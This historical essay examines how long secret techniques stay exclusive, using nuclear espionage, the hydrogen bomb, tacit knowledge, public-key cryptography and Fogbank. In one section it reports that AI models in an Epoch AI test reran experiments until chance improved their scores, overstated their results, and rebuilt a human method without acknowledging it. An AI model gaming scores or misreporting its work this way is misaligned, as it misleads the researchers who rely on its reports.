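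Spies helped the Soviet Union more by warning that spontaneous fission ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb, and by describing implosion, than by identifying plutonium as an option. Soviet physicists already expected plutonium to be fissile, and the Smyth Report openly discussed its production. The Soviet programme also pursued enriched uranium and plutonium at the same time.

Soviet physicists might well have discovered the problem on their own. Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission in uranium in 1940, so Soviet physicists would have known what to look for. They lacked plutonium to measure, but the experimental reactor could have given them tiny samples from 1947 onwards. The Americans had tested an implosion bomb a year after giving up on the plutonium gun. If Soviet scientists had found the problem in 1947 and taken twice as long to solve it, they would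 still have been ready in 1949, and the theft would have saved little or no time.

With worse luck, the project could have lost a year or more. If the scientists had discovered the problem only when the production reactor began supplying plutonium, implosion might have delayed the test until 1950 or later. If they had failed to make implosion work at all, they would have had to wait for highly enriched uranium until 1951, the earlier of Holloway's two dates. Espionage could therefore plausibly have saved one or two years, but only if Soviet scientists would otherwise have had more trouble with implosion than with plutonium production. It may also have saved much less.

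### Why a year or two could matter

Some people thought an earlier Soviet bomb made the world safer. Theodore Hall, one of the Los Alamos spies, suggested in old age that without it the United States might have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. The Federation of American Scientists, which cites estimates that the spies saved the Soviets about two years, observes that the West turned out not to be inclined to use its monopoly to attack deliberately.

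The Korean War is the main example of the harm that the Soviet Union's getting the bomb sooner may have done. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Stalin refused in 1948 to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the United States would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. North Korea invaded in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. If the test had come even a year later, Stalin would have had to decide without a proven bomb and might have delayed the war or refused to support it.

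The timing fits, but Stalin had other reasons to change his mind. American combat troops had left South Korea in mid-1949, and the Communists had won the civil war in China that autumn. It's also unclear how much confidence the bomb gave him. In 1946 he had told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. According to Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway's account, the test did not make Stalin feel secure, and it alarmed the United States before the Soviet Union had a significant nuclear force. American forces intervened in Korea within days of the invasion. If Stalin had expected the bomb to keep them out, he was wrong, but the expectation could still have influenced his decision.

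## Secrets that rivals can work out for themselves

Capable groups looking for the same idea may find it within weeks of one another. In March 1939 physicists in Paris and at Columbia University in New York found independently that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, which made a chain reaction conceivable. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia, tried to get both groups to keep quiet. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading American and British physicists were willing to hold back their papers but the French refused. Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact and feared losing credit and funding to whoever broke it. In April his group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

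### The graphite measurement of 1940

Szilard had more success a year later. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, made with a rare, heavy form of hydrogen. In April 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite looked promising. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, eventually asked him to keep it secret, and Fermi did.

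The following January in Heidelberg, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the same measurement as Fermi and got a figure more than twice as high. German physicists turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, think the secret mattered much less. The modern figure for how readily a carbon nucleus absorbs neutrons is about 3.2 millibarns. Fermi got 3.0 and Bothe got 7.5, just under the 7.8 that a German colleague had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. But Bothe was right that the graphite he had was unsuitable. It came from Siemens and was about twice as contaminated as the worst American graphite in Fermi's experiments, mainly with boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly.

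Bothe had tried to allow for impurities by burning some of the graphite and testing the ash. Much of the boron escaped during the burning, so he attributed the neutron absorption to the carbon itself. Fermi burned a sample of his own graphite that same month and was just as puzzled by the result. Szilard in New York and Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen each suspected that the boron was evaporating.

By February 1942 the German army knew about the boron impurities in graphite. It still ruled graphite out, because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Siemens had made its graphite from American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and German steelmakers needed all the coke they could get. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. They kept it because a Pennsylvania oil company had an unusually pure coke, and the War Production Board then took over the largest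 graphite manufacturer's capacity.

Park and colleagues make a good case that secrecy did not stop Germany from building a reactor in 1942, but their case is weaker for 1940. If German physicists had read Fermi's figure that summer, they would have had reason to suspect their graphite as soon as they tested it, and could have asked for better coke before the shortages got worse. They would still have needed the army to be willing to pay for it. Germany never made a determined attempt to build a graphite reactor, so we can't tell from this episode how long the secret would have delayed a rival that did.

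### What Flerov noticed in the journals

In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee was withholding everything it considered sensitive. The US government had no part in this, and the country was not yet at war.

In 1942, Georgii Flerov, a Red Army lieutenant and one of the discoverers of spontaneous fission, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov, later told the American physicist Herbert York that the lack of any American response to Flerov's discovery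 had helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. JF Ptak Science Books reproduces the remark.

Flerov's inference was correct, but it's hard to say how much difference his letter made. Soviet intelligence already had the stolen MAUD report, which supported the same conclusion.

American censorship did not alert the Germans. In 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) cites a passage in which one of them tells Werner Heisenberg he is surprised that they had known nothing of the American preparations. German scientists had also stopped publishing on fission when the war began, so they may not have found it odd that others did the same.

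Silence is informative only to someone who expected publications. Flerov had made a discovery that foreign physicists would normally have followed up, but none did. An organisation that publishes freely on every subject but one draws attention to that subject. It would reveal less by publishing little about anything, but its researchers would then get less help from outsiders.

### The hydrogen bomb

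Both superpowers badly wanted a hydrogen bomb, so its history is a better guide to how long an idea can stay secret from a determined rival. A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusing light nuclei. When President Truman ordered work on one in January 1950, nobody knew how to build it. Edward Teller had spent years on a design that did not seem to work. In the spring of 1951, he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, a two-stage bomb in which radiation from a fission explosion compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel. Its first test, codenamed Mike, took place in November 1952 and had a yield of more than 10 million tons of TNT, according to *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017).

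Soviet physicists reached the same idea in March and April 1954 and tested it on 22 November 1955. They were about three years behind both in finding the idea and in testing it.

Meanwhile the Soviet Union had been working on two other designs. One, the Tube, was a version of Teller's failed design. The other, the Layer Cake, worked well enough to produce 400 kilotons in August 1953, but its designers had trouble making it much more powerful. The Soviets gave up on the Tube at the beginning of 1954. Then, on 1 March, the Americans set off another very large explosion, codenamed Bravo. *The Race Accelerates*, a history by Goncharov, a physicist from the Soviet weapons laboratory, describes how his colleagues reasoned. The Americans had evidently found a good method. It could not be the Tube or anything like the Layer Cake, so it had to be a two-stage bomb. The Soviet physicists had already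 been considering two-stage bombs but had not seen how to use radiation for the compression, and now they worked it out within weeks.

Knowing that a problem has a solution gives researchers a reason to keep searching when they might otherwise give up. Bravo gave the Soviet scientists this knowledge, but Mike had given them much the same knowledge 16 months earlier, and Beria had responded by urging them to finish the Layer Cake. In 1952 they still had two designs of their own that might lead to a bomb as powerful as the American one. By March 1954 they had abandoned one and were losing faith in the other, so Bravo narrowed their search much more than Mike had.

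It's less clear that the Soviet discovery was fully independent. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, reports that Fuchs had told the Soviets about using radiation for compression, an idea he had worked on at Los Alamos in 1946. Fuchs later denied this to the FBI. Soviet designers treated the scheme as a complicated backup and never analysed it. This is understandable, since Teller and Ulam didn't see how to use the idea until 1951 either. Hans Bethe argued in 1952 that anything Fuchs knew would have led the Soviets into the same failure as the Americans, and Holloway thinks the Russian evidence supports him.

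Other explanations have less support. American physicists learned a good deal about the Layer Cake from its fallout, and Soviet physicists might have learned about Mike the same way, but according to Holloway the Soviets got nothing of interest from that test. A 2008 book claimed that another spy at Los Alamos gave the design away, but historians called the case sketchy, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). Wellerstein and Geist suspect that building the Layer Cake taught the Soviet designers much of what they needed, though they admit to inferring this from official histories that don't say it outright. Soviet physicists most likely made the discovery themselves, with an old hint in their files that they had not understood.

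Britain tested a megaton-scale two-stage bomb in November 1957, China in June 1967 and France in August 1968. All three knew from the start that hydrogen bombs worked. China took less than three years from its first fission bomb and France took more than eight, so the time a country needs depends on much more than knowing that such a bomb is possible.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tried to find out how far a country could get toward building a nuclear bomb without secret information. American analysts called the next, unknown country to build a bomb the "Nth country". The laboratory recruited David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics and knew little about nuclear weapons, and told them to design a bomb from published literature. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following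 year.

According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published declassified records of the experiment, the physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, in case a weapons designer gave something away by raising an eyebrow. If the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it on paper. Experienced bomb designers then calculated what would have happened and sent back the answer, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026).

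The physicists chose implosion over the simpler gun design, partly because they found it a more interesting problem. Two of the laboratory's reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about getting a bomb quickly. The team had a complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The final design was detailed enough for a machine shop to follow, and the bomb would have fitted in a truck. A Livermore weapons designer told them it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

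Dobson later said their big advantage over the wartime physicists was knowing that a bomb could work. They also had two decades of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. In 1945, Khariton's team had the Smyth Report but much less other published research. The experiment therefore makes it somewhat more believable that Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb quickly without Fuchs, but it does not show how quickly.

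The three physicists also didn't build anything, so they never had to cast an explosive charge or machine plutonium, and the verdict on their design was based on other people's calculations. They had access to Livermore's computers. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

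They had done only a small part of the job. The laboratory estimated that a plutonium reactor and its processing plants would cost about $60 million, and that running them would take several hundred people and 100 tons of uranium a year.

### Public-key cryptography

Knowledge of the atomic and hydrogen bombs spread partly because everyone could see them explode, whereas an idea in cryptography can stay completely hidden. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages normally had to share a secret key first. With public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps a second key secret to decrypt it.

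James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that non-secret encryption was possible. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* calls his scheme thoroughly impractical, but it showed that a better one might exist. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Malcolm Williamson described another in an internal paper of January 1974, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*.

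Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, knew nothing of this when they published the general idea in 1976. A year later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, found essentially the same method as Cocks. The method became known as RSA, after their initials. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

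GCHQ therefore had the general idea to itself for about six years and the practical method for about four. Nobody outside had seen a demonstration or noticed a gap in the journals, so these figures come closer than the bomb cases to showing how long an idea stays secret when nothing gives it away. But they come from a single case, and probably an unusually short one. Historians can time a rediscovery only if it has happened and the original owner then admits to having had the idea first, so an idea that GCHQ found in 1970 and nobody else has found since would be missing from the record.

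Discovery may also come sooner when more people are looking. GCHQ took three years to get from Ellis's proof to a practical method, while outside researchers took about one year after Diffie and Hellman published. Two intervals are weak evidence, and luck may explain the difference, but the effect is plausible. Suppose one research group would take ten years on average to find an idea, with the same chance of success every year. Five such groups working independently would make the first discovery after two years on average. If the successful group kept quiet, each of the others would still need another ten years on average. A secret can therefore stop being exclusive long before any particular rival is likely to discover it.

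Rival groups are seldom fully independent. Fermi and Bothe both relied on the same inaccurate measurement, made at Columbia in 1935, of how carbon scatters neutrons. Intelligence from the United States first interested Soviet physicists in hydrogen bombs, and they then spent years on the Tube, a design for one. When rivals share a mistake, adding more of them speeds up discovery less than it would if they worked independently.

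### Can AI models rediscover a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a controlled test of rediscovery that the research group Epoch AI ran in 2026, with AI models as the researchers. Epoch asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new post-training technique. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

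Neither model came close to matching the human method. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15 percent after adjusting for slower training. Its gains seem to have come from already published techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote reports that overstated how good and original their results were.

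The models did better when the goal was to improve a number and existing ideas were enough. In a contest run by the AI company Prime Intellect, models tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record, but no model found a fundamentally new method.

The Epoch test gives little evidence of how fast human rivals could rediscover a secret technique. It covered one invention and compared the models with a finished paper, not with a human team with the same starting point and budget. A rival company has many researchers who can read new work and talk to one another, and it can spend far more on computing. It may also have seen a competitor's product succeed, as with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which rivals matched within months. Sol and Fable 5 had a score to beat but no product to study for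 clues.

Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither fully matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. Even with the idea in writing, these models still had much of the work left to do to match its inventors' result.

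## Tacit knowledge and the claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

People who have a full written description of a technique may still fail to make it work. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who had moved to Britain, called what they lack tacit knowledge, saying that "we can know more than we can tell". He had a political reason for stressing it. In 1939 the British scientist J. D. Bernal called for the state to plan research, and Polanyi, alarmed by what Hitler and Stalin had done to science, thought state planning would ruin it. Dennis explains that tacit knowledge supported Polanyi's position because, if the knowledge that research depends on is personal, the state can never possess it, so officials have no business directing scientists.

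Historians and sociologists later used the idea of tacit knowledge to explain why techniques spread more slowly than papers. When the American physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented the machine. The laboratory had published many papers on it, but only people who had already built a cyclotron seemed able to build another.

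### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. No other laboratory had got above about half an atmosphere. The Canadians had run their first version in 1968 and kept it secret for two years. The TEA laser, as it soon became known, cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built one could build another of the simplest type in a few days.

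Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building the laser reached seven British laboratories. He interviewed scientists at all seven and at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build it. Of the 12 transfers of know-how that he mapped, four involved a person moving for a long period.

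Even a visit was often not enough, because the people with working lasers did not fully understand them. One developer told Collins he had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which one British group found impossibly difficult. A second British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought the first group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the second.

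He gives another example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold a large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long for the laser to work.

Advice such as "keep the lead short" or "banister rail will do" is easy to write down. As with the Iranian centrifuge gloves, the knowledge was tacit only until somebody noticed that it mattered. Scientists also withheld some details deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Hosts answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. The study shows that papers left out a great deal, but it can't separate what the scientists could not write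 down from what they had not noticed or preferred to keep to themselves.

A case involving sapphire looks more like a skill that is hard to describe. According to Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), physicists in Moscow claimed to have measured the quality of sapphire crystals with a precision that Western laboratories could not reproduce, and the dispute ran for about two decades. The Russians hung each crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, and their exact technique was too subtle to describe. A Glasgow group succeeded only after its members visited Moscow and one of the Russians came to Glasgow.

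### The uninvention argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied this line of thought to the bomb. They were arguing against the common view that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons because the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. They agreed that the physics in textbooks would survive anything short of a social catastrophe. Their argument concerns the rest of what a bomb-maker has to know:

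1. Designing and making a nuclear weapon takes judgment that documents and computer programs do not contain.
2. People acquire this judgment by working beside experienced designers and by comparing their predictions with the results of tests.
3. Skill that nobody practises decays, and it disappears if the last people who have it die without training successors.
4. So if design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, a state that wanted the bomb again could not simply copy the old drawings. It would have to reinvent the weapon.

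Uninvention, as MacKenzie and Spinardi used the word, could be reversed. A state could build the bomb again, but it would have to relearn the skill, and they saw no reason in principle why that should be easier than learning it the first time. They hoped the work would take long enough for other countries to notice. They also thought some knowledge could be lost by accident if states kept their weapons but stopped testing and designing them.

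Few people would deny that skills fade without practice. The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented depends on how much judgment it takes to build a first bomb and how quickly a new group can acquire that judgment.

### Evidence from the weapons laboratories

MacKenzie and Spinardi begin with the unplanned growth of Los Alamos from a few dozen people to about 3,000. Some physicists had thought the bomb would be easy to make once they had the plutonium, which is why Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, wrote that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The scientists expected to get a suitable gun from the military, but nobody made one, so they had to design most of it themselves. In 18 months of work on implosion, the laboratory used more than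 20,000 explosive castings in its trials and rejected many others.

The physics of 1943 was not enough, but the missing knowledge may not have been tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the laboratory might have needed only explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering, though they think the history suggests it needed tacit knowledge too.

Los Alamos is also a difficulty for their argument. In April 1943 nobody had designed a working atomic bomb. The laboratory had no experienced designers and no past tests to learn from, yet it exploded a bomb 27 months later. Its staff learned on the job whatever judgment the work required, though they had a great deal of talent and money.

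MacKenzie and Spinardi drew their second kind of evidence from interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers were using computer programs of between 100,000 and a million lines but did not trust the programs alone. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the actual force of the explosion came within 25 percent of it. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". A recruit with a suitable background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had about 50 good designers by one estimate and about 70 by another.

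Production also took judgment. Parts picked up small nicks and scratches, and the plants could not afford to discard or fully test them all, so they asked designers at the laboratories to decide whether the damage mattered. Designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system.

Some of the designers had a reason to stress their own judgment. They were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and the case for testing would be weaker if computer programs could replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this problem, but reply that the importance of tacit knowledge was not denied by the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban, or by the computing specialists, who might have wanted to promote their programs.

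An earlier US pause in nuclear testing, which lasted about three years from 1958, is better evidence than anyone's opinion. Interviewees recalled that some senior staff left and that the others, especially the young, came to believe their calculations. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some of their weapons. Without tests, the designers had lost track of where their calculations were wrong, though they still knew how to make a bomb.

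Both the interviews and the pause concern advanced weapons, which designers had made so small and light for their power that minor changes could spoil them. One source told MacKenzie and Spinardi that in simpler, larger weapons much of the physics is "quite forgiving", and a state's first bomb is likely to be of that kind. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi also conceded that nothing in their research ruled out somebody making a crude device reasonably quickly by taking short cuts.

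The Nth Country Experiment seems to support that concession, since its three newcomers had not trained under experienced designers. But such designers supplied their test results, so the newcomers still drew on the judgment that, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, documents leave out. A real country starting from the open literature would have had to run the tests itself.

### The record of spread

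If written knowledge were enough, the countries that came later should have found bomb design fairly easy. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the programmes' dates, their contact with earlier designers, and whether they began by copying:

| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | Years taken | Significant contact with an earlier design team | Began by copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
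| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | no | no |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | no | yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | yes | yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | no | no sign of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | no | no |

Every later programme took longer than the American one, even the two that set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb. Khariton asked for 70 people to start the Soviet weapons laboratory. Officials questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The Soviet Union gave China a lot of help with reactors and training but very little with weapons. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When these advisers left in 1960, they shredded their papers on implosion, but did it badly enough that the Chinese could still read them.

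The dates are weak evidence about tacit knowledge because they include the years each country spent producing plutonium or enriched uranium. The Soviet project probably had everything else it needed before it had enough plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that nobody can tell from these dates how long the design work alone would have taken. The countries also differed in spending and urgency.

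The test results fit the argument less well. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country's first test had succeeded. If countries had lacked essential skills, at least some of those tests should have failed. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against a strong version of their view. The best reply is that each country had spent years working on explosives, metals and electronics before its first test, and had learned the skills by then. That is consistent with reinvention, but it means reinvention was very reliable. The clearest disappointment came after they wrote, when North Korea's first test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton.

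Tacit knowledge seems to have mattered less for hydrogen bombs. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made the step faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that a shortage of tacit knowledge hinders a country most when it is building its first bomb.

### Livermore, Britain and Pakistan

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in September 1952. Staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a nuclear weapon. Their first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed. The first explosion was so weak that the tower holding the bomb was left standing. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory did not have a successful test until March 1955.

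Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and its first two bombs used a novel core material in the hope of making weapons smaller. Their failures show that documents about one design were a poor guide to whether a very different one would work. Dennis treats the failures as an excellent example of how hard nuclear weapons are to build, even for well-trained people with full access to secret documents, but they don't show that people with good documents cannot copy a bomb.

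Livermore's timeline also excludes the time needed to produce plutonium and uranium, because the laboratory could draw on the national stock. It needed 30 months from its opening to its first success, about as long as Los Alamos had taken. It had documents and some technical help from Los Alamos, but it was also trying something harder. A reasonable guess is therefore that a state with the fissile material and the old papers, lacking only experienced designers, would need two or three years, much less than the phrase "reinventing the bomb" suggests.

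Britain had scientists with Los Alamos experience, which Livermore mostly lacked. More than 20 British scientists had worked there, across its divisions, and several had played central parts. They had to leave their papers behind, so they wrote a manual from memory that they hoped would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Klaus Fuchs was especially helpful because he remembered the work outstandingly well, having spied on it, and unlike his colleagues he had taken documents with him.

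It still took Britain five years. The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but nobody had seen every part of the work, and they knew little about handling plutonium metal. They also could not keep to the American design. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe to take off with a complete weapon and decided to finish assembling theirs in flight. They then worried that this could accidentally set off a chain reaction, and changed the design in 1950 and again in 1951. Planners in 1944 had expected the whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people, but by early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

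MacKenzie and Spinardi present this as evidence that copying is hard, but it is also evidence against giving too much weight to personal contact. Soviet designers, who had never met the Americans and worked only from papers, copied the same bomb a year faster than Britain. The comparison is unfair to Britain because Stalin gave his project every priority, while British government departments were slow to release skilled staff. Even so, having 20 people who had been at Los Alamos gave Britain no obvious advantage in speed. The skill there had belonged to an organisation of thousands, and a small group could take away only part of it.

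Pakistan would be the clearest test if outsiders knew more about its programme. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a detailed bomb design, reportedly for a missile warhead that China had tested in 1966. According to one account, the Pakistanis still took several years to master implosion. Dennis cites news reports that China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and he thinks this hardly sped up the programme. If both reports are true, Pakistan had a proven design and the material to build it, and mainly lacked skill and equipment. But the evidence comes from unnamed officials and press reports, and Pakistan did not test a bomb until 1998, so outsiders cannot say when it first had a working one.

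### How newcomers get the skill

Dennis draws a more modest conclusion than MacKenzie and Spinardi. He thinks missing tacit knowledge rarely stops a weapons programme but does slow it down, because the programme fails more often early on and spends more on trial and error. He thinks other governments can use the delay for diplomacy or economic pressure. The cases fit his conclusion better than the stronger claim that the technology could be lost, because every determined country with enough material and money eventually acquired the skill.

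Some of the skill comes from outside weapons work. People who run reactors learn how to handle fissile material and predict how neutrons behave in it, and the mining and arms industries employ experts on explosives. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would sell their expertise abroad. Carrigan found that the feared exodus never happened and that successful nuclear states have almost never relied on foreign recruits. These states sent their own scientists to foreign laboratories, often under civilian programmes, and brought them home. Five of South Africa's laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A world that gave up nuclear weapons but kept nuclear power would therefore still train people in much of what a weapons programme needs.

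Equipment can also replace tacit knowledge. In the early days of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine that users need only learn to run. If the same thing happened throughout weapons work, a state could buy equipment to make up for the experience it lacked.

From the mid-1970s, Iraq tried to build a nuclear bomb by searching the scientific literature thoroughly and buying specialised machinery from Western companies, but it still had none in 1991. Inspectors who dismantled the programme after the Gulf War found that it had gone through at least five designs, all primitive, though each improved on the last. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this as evidence that buying machines does not remove the need for skilled people. But Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in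 1981, which pushed Iraq towards the harder route of enriching uranium. Iraq never enriched enough for a single bomb, so a better design team could not have tested a weapon any sooner.

### Fogbank

The United States has lost and recovered the ability to make one part of its nuclear weapons. Fogbank is the codename of a material in some American warheads. The government has never said what it is or what it does. Its makers finished their work in the 1980s, and in the early 1990s officials decided to end production and dismantle the plant. In 2000 they decided to resume production to refurbish the Navy's W76 warhead. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports, citing a Los Alamos journal article, that the government had by then lost nearly all its institutional knowledge of how to make the material.

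GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the production problems had cost $69 million. The first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year late. The auditors concluded that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible, had lost the knowledge because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had retired or left.

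The agency denied that anyone had lost the recipe, in a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said it was starting up a complicated plant from nothing and had run into the expected problems, made worse by the loss of experienced staff. The Center instead blamed bad management, and pointed out that the auditors had criticised the agency for failing to manage a risk it knew about.

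The Los Alamos article makes the agency's denial hard to accept in full. The first new batches of Fogbank were not good enough, and investigators eventually found that they lacked an impurity the original material had contained and needed. A modern cleaning process was removing the substance in the ingredients that produced it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or taught it to an apprentice. Better records and fewer retirements might therefore not have helped.

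The recovery was fairly quick, taking about a year and a half at most. The agency dated the start of the problems to the 2007 fiscal year, which began in October 2006, and it was producing good material by spring 2008. It described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old. Once investigators had identified the impurity, anyone could write it into the instructions.

A warhead that nobody can test may pass inspection and still have similar surprises. When 22 current and retired leaders of Los Alamos met in 1993 to discuss its future, several worried about this. One thought there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes how it now tries to preserve its knowledge with a dedicated research centre for its weapons records and new ways of teaching its staff.

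Fogbank's makers also had advantages that a disarmed country would lack. The rest of the weapons complex was still running, and it had laboratories, money, and a customer waiting for the warheads. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last. A country would also have to dismantle the institutions and material supplies that support the weapons, and people would have to stop seeing the bomb as worth having.

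## Stealth aircraft and jet engines: when a stolen design is not enough

In the 1940s Soviet engineers copied an American bomber and a British jet engine within a few years, without working alongside their designers. Three B-29 bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok in the second half of 1944, and the Soviet Union, still neutral in the war against Japan, kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29, the most advanced bomber of its day. Tupolev's staff took one apart, measured and drew every part, and had their own version, the Tu-4, flying by May 1947. The B-29 had first flown in September 1942, so the lag was under five years, and the copying took less than two.

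The work still required some engineering judgment. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses, so for each panel the engineers had to choose a sheet that was slightly too thick or too thin and recalculate the weight and strength. For the engines, they used a Soviet design descended from an American engine that the Soviets had already built under licence.

In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviet Union its Nene jet engine, then one of the most powerful in the world. The MiG-15 fighter first flew with a Nene in December 1947, and by 1948 Soviet factories were making unlicensed copies of the engine. The hardest part to copy was the alloy in the turbine blades, which had to stay strong when very hot. Soviet metallurgists had to work out its composition themselves. In November 1950 MiG-15s with an improved version of the engine began fighting American jets over Korea.

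### How slowly stealth spread

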